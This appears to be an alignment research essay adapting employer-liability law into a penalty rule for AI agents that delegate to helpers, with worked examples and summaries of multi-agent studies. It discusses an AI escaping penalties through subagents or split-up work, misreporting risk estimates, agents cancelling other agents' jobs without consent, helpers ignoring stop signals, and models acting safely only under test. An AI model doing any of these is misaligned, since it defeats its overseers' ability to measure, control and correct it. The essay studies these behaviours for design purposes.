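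Nobody seems to have published this rule as a design for an AI's goal. The formula and examples here extend the legal idea, and no one has tried them on a working system. Yao (2026) compares an AI agent that drifts from its task to an employee on a frolic and detour, but the comparison is meant for courts. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) examines when to delegate, weighing how far an agent's values differ from the user's against the agent's accuracy and its "reach", the acts available to it. It concludes that an agent needs nearly perfect alignment to be trusted with every problem, but may not need it to be trusted with one particular problem. That supports including the helper's powers in the rule, since a badly aligned helper with few powers may be safe enough.

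### The added share

Let *o* be a kind of harm, such as the loss of important files. Let D be the delegation, meaning everything the AI hands over, including its instructions, its choice of helper, the access it grants and the time it allows. Let B be the baseline, the situation without the delegation. P(o|D) and P(o|B) are the chances of the harm in each. The added share is:

(P(o|D) − P(o|B)) / P(o|D)

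This is the fraction of the risk that would disappear if the AI did not delegate. Under Sykes's measure of enterprise causation, a court would charge the same fraction to an employer.

Suppose an AI office assistant delegates the clean-up of a shared drive to a helper program that can delete any file. The chance that someone loses important files that week is 0.020 with the helper and 0.001 without it, because people sometimes delete things by mistake. The helper therefore adds 95 per cent of the risk. It can also email staff and clients about old files. The chance that a client receives a rude email from the office is 0.0011 with the helper and 0.0010 without it, so the helper adds 9 per cent of that risk. Lost files are characteristic of this clean-up, while rude emails are mostly a risk of office life, like the ordinary risks of the community that Friendly excluded in *Bushey*.

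Suppose the penalty for losing the files is 10,000 points. If the assistant bears only the added share, it loses 9,500 points when the files are lost. Since that happens with probability 0.020, the expected charge is 190 points. If the assistant gives the helper access only to one folder of temporary files, the probability of loss falls to 0.003, the added share to two-thirds, and the expected charge to 20 points. The assistant gains 170 points by narrowing the access, so it will do so without a rule about file permissions, unless it would lose more than that in unfinished work.

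The expected charge always equals the size of the loss multiplied by the added probability, here 10,000 × 0.019. In the delivery example, a company that paid a fixed fifth of every loss had too little reason to buy precautions. The AI avoids this problem because its share of the loss falls as the plan becomes safer. Until the risk reaches the baseline, each reduction in risk lowers the expected charge by as many points as it would if the AI bore the whole loss.

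### A threshold or a proportion

Courts usually hold an employer liable for all of a loss or none of it. The equivalent counting rule would charge the AI the full loss if the added share is above some threshold, say one-half, and nothing otherwise. The table compares the expected charges, with the loss from a rude email set at 100 points.

| Harm | Chance with the helper | Chance without | Added share | Charge with a threshold | Proportional charge |
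|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File loss, access to the whole drive | 0.020 | 0.001 | 95% | 200 | 190 |
| File loss, access to one folder | 0.003 | 0.001 | 67% | 30 | 20 |
| Rude email | 0.0011 | 0.0010 | 9% | 0 | 0.01 |

The two versions hardly differ here, but the threshold is easy to exploit. If a harm has a background chance of one in a hundred, a helper can nearly double that chance without the added risk being counted. With a loss of 10,000 points, the AI could impose up to 100 points of expected harm each time it delegated. It could also divide the work among, say, ten helpers who each add 0.0005 to a background chance of 0.001. Each one, compared with the background alone, accounts for a third of the risk, so none of them counts. Together they raise the chance to 0.006 and account for five-sixths of it.

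Shavell found the same weakness in law, in cases where nobody knows whether the defendant or something else caused the harm. *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (Shavell, 1983) shows that making people liable in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm leads to ideal behaviour and is better than any other criterion. The 1985 version explains that a threshold such as 50 per cent can leave some parties with too little liability, because the probability that they caused the harm regularly falls below it.

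A purely proportional charge has a different fault. In the earlier example of a hundred drivers who worked for one day, the dispatcher lost an expected 365 points over ten years when its goal counted every injury that would not have happened otherwise. The proportional charge is also 365 points, because it is the added harm multiplied by the penalty for that harm. It would therefore give the AI the same reason to interfere in the drivers' lives.

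The word "significantly" in the rule has to exclude such effects. If each driver would have had a 5 per cent chance of injuring someone over those ten years anyway, the day's work accounts for about 7 per cent of the risk. The designers could ignore any harm whose added share is below a floor of, say, 20 per cent, and charge in proportion above it. The expected charge would still jump at the floor, but for the lost files it would jump by only 2.5 points, compared with 20 at a threshold of one-half. The designers would also have to add up all the helpers on a task before applying the floor, or the AI could divide the work to stay under it. The floor leaves some real harm uncounted, including those 365 points, but it gives the AI no stake in what a hundred strangers do over ten years.

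### Evidence that delegation adds risk

The Canadian justices in *Jacobi* had no figures on whether a club leader's job made abuse more likely. Designers of AI agents can get such figures more easily by running the same task many times with and without delegation. Several studies in 2026 came close to doing this by comparing delegation with a single agent that did all the work.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient, but they could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them and nobody else would cost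 an average of $1,445 a patient. Each run therefore showed how the agents chose between safety and money. The researchers compared one agent with a team of nine that used the same model. In the team, a project manager split the work into modules for eight programmers. The researchers ran most combinations about thirty times.

With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, programs written by teams caught about 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than programs written by one agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 1 and 5 points for the two least capable. Because a team's miss rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, a gap of 59 points means that at least 59 per cent of the Mythos Preview teams' misses were due to using a team.

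The researchers traced most of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix it when they noticed. On average across the models, controlling for these three behaviours reduced the gap from 24 points to 4. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and able to change any part of it.

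These results support a counting rule based on risk rather than on a helper's wrongdoing. Each programmer had completed its assigned module, so there might be no misconduct to count. The manager created the danger by dividing the work so that nobody checked the whole, and the characteristic-risk rule would count that danger against the manager. Employer liability requires the employee to have committed a tort, but a counting rule need not include that requirement.

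The evidence comes only from Anthropic's models, one of which, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also labelled the agents' behaviour. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, the teams' safety scores were 3 to 17 points lower, but the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents acting for different people who shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, they compared one agent serving everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent. In the clinic, urgent patients needed appointments on a full calendar, so an agent had to move a routine patient and rebook them. The table shows how often this failed for four of the models when a patient's details arrived over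 several calls, and the added share calculated from those rates. The last column gives the added share when all the details came in one call.

| Model | One agent fails | Separate agents fail | Added share, several calls | Added share, one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.4% | 29.8% | 48% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.4% | 55.2% | 27% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 7.4% | 43.1% | 83% | 56% |
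| GPT-5.6-terra | 29.8% | 55.1% | 46% | 3% |

No agent in this study was another's helper, so the study measures the risk of dividing work among agents, which is only part of the risk of delegating it. The risk added by dividing the work depends heavily on the agents' instructions. Three extra instructions, such as to offer urgent patients only same-day appointments, raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. A single agent succeeded 84.3 per cent of the time, but the researchers gave the extra instructions only to the teams. An AI whose goal counts the added risk would have a reason to find such instructions.

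In the setting closest to delegation, *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 49 harmful requests. Each model received the requests alone, and then as a principal that could pass the work to a second copy of itself. The rate of full compliance rose for four models. DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 30.6 to 77.6 per cent, an added share of 61 per cent. The rate fell from 20.4 to 4.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 24.5 to 20.4 per cent for Kimi-K2.5, though Kimi's change is only two requests.

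Part of the rise may not be due to delegation. The principal's instructions put it under pressure to perform, and the paper describes no such pressure on the model working alone. The paper also counts a request as fully executed if the second model carried out whatever the principal passed on, even if the principal had first removed the harmful part. This matters a lot for GPT-5, which passed on the harmful intent intact in only 2 per cent of cases. DeepSeek did so in 65 per cent, so the counting method is less likely to account for its increase.

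### Describing the task and the harm

An AI could describe the clean-up as "tidying the temporary folder", which would make the loss of a signed contract seem unrelated to the task. Courts have the same problem with job descriptions. In *Jacobi*, the best answer was to include every feature of the job that the employer chose and that affected the danger.

Designers can apply this to an AI more strictly than a court can to an employer, because the AI's logs record the instructions and permissions it gave the helper. If the helper could delete any file on the drive, D includes that power, however the AI described the task.

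Choosing a description of the harm is harder. If the harm is "the loss of the March invoices by this helper" or "a rude email from this helper's account", it could not have happened without the delegation, so the added share is 100 per cent. Described this narrowly, any harm a helper causes is characteristic of its task. If the harm is "some mishap in the office this week", with a background chance of 30 per cent, the helper raises the chance only to about 31.3 per cent. The added share is then about 4 per cent, and nothing counts as characteristic.

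The designers should therefore choose the categories before the AI starts work, and base them on what the victim loses and how much. Sykes did something similar when he defined a wrong by the size of the liability. Losing irreplaceable records would then be a different harm from losing an hour's work, whichever program deleted them. A fixed list will omit kinds of harm that nobody thought of, but a catch-all category based on the difference in total expected loss with and without the delegation would still include them if they were large.

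### Choosing the baseline

The studies of AI teams compare delegation with one agent doing the work itself. That comparison is sensible for studying teams, but it is a bad baseline for the counting rule. Suppose the office assistant would have a 0.015 chance of losing the files if it did the clean-up itself. The helper adds only 0.005 to that chance, so the expected charge for delegating is 50 points. If the assistant does the work, it is charged in full for its own mistakes, and the expected charge is 150 points. It will therefore delegate to a helper that is more likely to lose the files than it is. A more careless assistant would be charged even less for delegating to the same helper.

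Compared with nobody doing the clean-up, the assistant loses 190 points by delegating it and 140 by doing it itself, so it delegates only if the time saved is worth more than 50 points. Sykes compared employment with unemployment, rather than with another job, for a similar reason.

Leaving a task undone can also do harm. If nobody cleans the drive, it may fill up and bring down the booking system. Delegating the clean-up reduces the chance of that, so the added share is negative. If the AI earned points for the reduction, it would have a reason to let dangers grow so that its helpers could remove them. It is safer to set negative shares to zero and reward the clean-up through the task itself.

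Doing nothing can also be a misleading baseline for measuring an AI's side effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) warns that a poorly chosen baseline can give an AI bad incentives, such as interfering with events unrelated to its task. It also points out that an AI escapes any penalty for harm that would have happened had it done nothing. This fails when the AI is already driving a car, because the car would leave the road if the AI did nothing. Similarly, an assistant that had carelessly started deleting files could hand over the job halfway through, and the baseline would already include part of the damage.

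Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows how an AI can use a helper to avoid a penalty whose baseline resets each turn. In a small grid world, an AI loses points when an action changes its ability to reach a red button, compared with doing nothing on that turn. The AI builds a helper, programs it to wait two turns and then do as it pleases, and switches it on. No single step changes the AI's own ability to reach the button, so it loses no points. The AI does nothing from then on, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the helper does.

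The counting rule measures harm, not the AI's abilities, but a baseline that was updated at each step would include the helper as soon as the helper existed. The designers should fix the baseline when they give the AI its job, before it acts. Armstrong also argues that subagents are very hard to define in general, and asks whether a boulder the AI sets rolling would be one. If the designers apply the same formula to everything the AI sets in motion, including its own acts, they don't need a special rule for the boulder.

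### Bad helpers, lasting helpers and chains of helpers

An AI that must not break into the warehouse's system might choose a helper that is likely to do so without orders. The rule covers this if D includes the choice of helper, because the chance of a break-in is high with that helper, even if it is low with most others. But the AI could then prefer helpers it knows nothing about. Gabison and Xian note that the law requires people who delegate work to take care in choosing who does it. The designers can require something similar by treating an unknown helper as one of the riskier helpers of its type until the AI has checked its record. Checking then lowers the charge for a good helper, so the AI has a reason to check.

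A helper's good record when working alone may mislead an AI that delegates to it. In the study by Ying and colleagues, GPT-5 fully complied with 22.5 per cent of the harmful requests when it worked alone, but with 61.2 per cent when it took instructions from a more permissive model. The AI should therefore look at how a helper behaves when following another model's instructions.

Helpers can also outlive their tasks. If the AI is charged for harm only when it happens, it has a reason to stay switched on and keep the helper under control. The designers can avoid this by charging the AI when it hands over the task, based on the harm they expect over the helper's whole life. Suppose the clean-up helper keeps its access after the task, and each day adds a 0.0001 chance of losing the files. Over 200 days this adds about 200 points to the expected charge, which the AI avoids if the access ends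 with the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends ending access with the task for high-stakes work, and withdrawing it automatically if a helper starts to behave suspiciously.

Settling the charge at the start means that the assistant's score gives it no reason to step in if it learns at noon that the helper has misread its instructions and is about to delete the contracts. The designers could instead keep the charge open until a fixed time, such as six o'clock, and then settle it on the latest estimate. The assistant would have some reason to avoid being switched off before six, but none afterwards.

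A helper that keeps working after the designers have pressed the stop button is a special case. No helper would be working after a stop without the delegation, so the delegation accounts for all of this risk, and the designers can treat creating such a helper as a harm in itself. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes something close to this, a goal that penalizes creating agents that do not accept correction or do not pass that property on to the agents they create. It assumes that the designers already know which actions create such agents. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates an agent that can build either of two equally expensive helpers to make cars, one of which ignores stop signals. Under the corrected goal, the agent avoided that helper but also acquired a weak incentive to lobby. A penalty that depended on how likely people were to press the button might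 have a similar effect, so a fixed penalty for each such helper seems safer.

Helpers may hire helpers of their own. Suppose the clean-up helper passes a quarter of its jobs to a cheaper program that has a 0.060 chance of losing files. The overall chance rises from 0.020 to 0.030, and the assistant's expected charge rises from 190 to 290 points. The assistant will forbid subcontracting unless it is worth more than 100 points. Tomašev and colleagues likewise argue that an agent cannot excuse itself by blaming a subcontractor. They also want each agent to pass on only the permissions that the subtask needs.

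The baseline should stay the same along the whole chain. Suppose each of ten helpers makes the risk one and a half times what it was under the previous helper. If the designers compare each helper with the one before it, each accounts for only a third of the risk, but by the end of the chain the risk is about 58 times its original level. Each AI in the chain should therefore answer for all the added risk below it, measured against nobody doing the task. A court would then have to decide who pays the victim, but an AI's score is not money, so several AIs can lose points for the same harm.

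### Estimating the probabilities

The charge depends on the probabilities, so an AI that supplies its own can change its score without changing anything else. If the office assistant puts the background chance of losing files at 0.010 instead of 0.001, its expected charge falls from 190 to 100 points. This can happen without deliberate lying, because training that rewards high scores also rewards whatever habits of estimation produce them.

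The AI that delegates should therefore not set the figures. The designers could take them from records of similar tasks, from a separate model that they score only on its accuracy, or from trials. The usual statistical test would need a few hundred trials of each kind to tell a chance of 0.020 from a chance of 0.001. Telling 0.0011 from 0.0010 would take about 1.6 million of each kind, but the floor makes it unnecessary to measure so small a difference. So the rule is easiest to apply where delegation changes the risk most, and hardest near the floor.

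Trials may underestimate risk because a helper may be careful only when it is being tested. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that models can tell when they are being evaluated. Trials also provide little evidence about tasks that nobody has delegated before, which may be the most dangerous. For these tasks, designers could start with a high estimate of the risk and lower it as evidence accumulates, although that would make the AI slow to use helpers for anything new.

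### Prices and bans

If an AI's goal includes a penalty for harm, the AI will still risk the harm when it expects to gain more than it loses. Suppose delivering the late consignment is worth 150 points, and telling a helper to do whatever it takes adds a one-in-ten chance of a break-in, which carries a penalty of 1,000 points. The expected penalty is 100 points, so the AI goes ahead. That reasoning may be right for a scratched van, since a business can't make deliveries without risking scratches, but designers do not want an AI to risk a break-in whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty.

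Raising the penalty does not solve this. If the penalty for a break-in is a million points, the AI also loses 100 points for using an ordinary helper that adds a one-in-ten-thousand chance of one, and it will give up much of its useful delegation. For the gravest harms, the designers need a limit as well as a penalty. They could forbid the AI to add more than a fixed amount to the chance of any harm on a short list. The limit has to cover all its delegations together, because the AI could otherwise stay within it each time and far exceed it in total. The law also uses both, since employers pay damages for a rape or an assault and the criminal law punishes the person who committed it.

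When the AI reaches the limit, it has to stop or ask a person. Tomašev and colleagues propose liability firebreaks in long chains of delegation, points where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down the chain or halt and ask the person in charge for new authority. An agent that accepts responsibility can still weigh that liability against the benefits of going ahead, so for the listed harms only halting is acceptable.

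Current models do not calculate a score as the dispatcher does, and training shapes their behaviour less precisely. When Ying and colleagues tested a safeguard they call accountability tracing, it cut the rate at which DeepSeek-V3.2 passed on harmful instructions from 65.3 to 6.1 per cent, but raised GPT-5's rate of full execution from 36.7 to 53.1 per cent. Designers would have to test whether a counting rule changed a real model's behaviour in the intended direction.

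### The incentive to control helpers

Employers who pay for their workers' wrongs have a reason to watch those workers. The same incentive could lead an AI to surveil or coerce the people it delegates to. The characteristic-risk rule weakens this incentive because the AI gains nothing by preventing harms that the task did not make more likely, or by pushing a risk below its baseline. If a driver has a 0.0010 chance of injuring someone on the round and would have had a 0.0008 chance without the job, the AI can gain only by removing the extra 0.0002. Under a rule that counted every foreseeable injury, it would gain by removing the full 0.0010, perhaps by keeping him off the roads altogether.

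If the charge is settled at a fixed time, the AI also gains nothing by watching the drivers afterwards. But it can still demand control at the start as a condition of the work, for example by insisting on a camera in the driver's home because tired drivers crash more often. Sykes noted in passing that when liability leads some people to monitor others, any undesirable loss of liberty is itself an economic cost. The designers can follow him by putting intrusion on the list of harms. Nobody would have filmed the driver at home without the job, so the added share is 100 per cent, and the AI would have to weigh the camera against the accidents it prevents. If the helper is a person, some intrusions should also be on the list of forbidden harms.

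Much of the control over software helpers is welcome, since narrow file access is a form of it. But experiments by Paliskara and colleagues show both the temptation to take control and an alternative. When agents shared a computing budget, OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or cut back other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times in an average run, and runs in which this happened usually scored higher. Yet teams with a leader did better than teams without one at every size, whether only the leader could change jobs or it could merely advise. In a related test, where agents competed to have their code merged before a deadline, telling Opus 5 agents the order of priority worked about as well as giving them a leader. An AI that wants to lower its charge may therefore have options short of taking control, though it will choose them only if they count less against its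 goal or if its designers have attached a heavy penalty to control.
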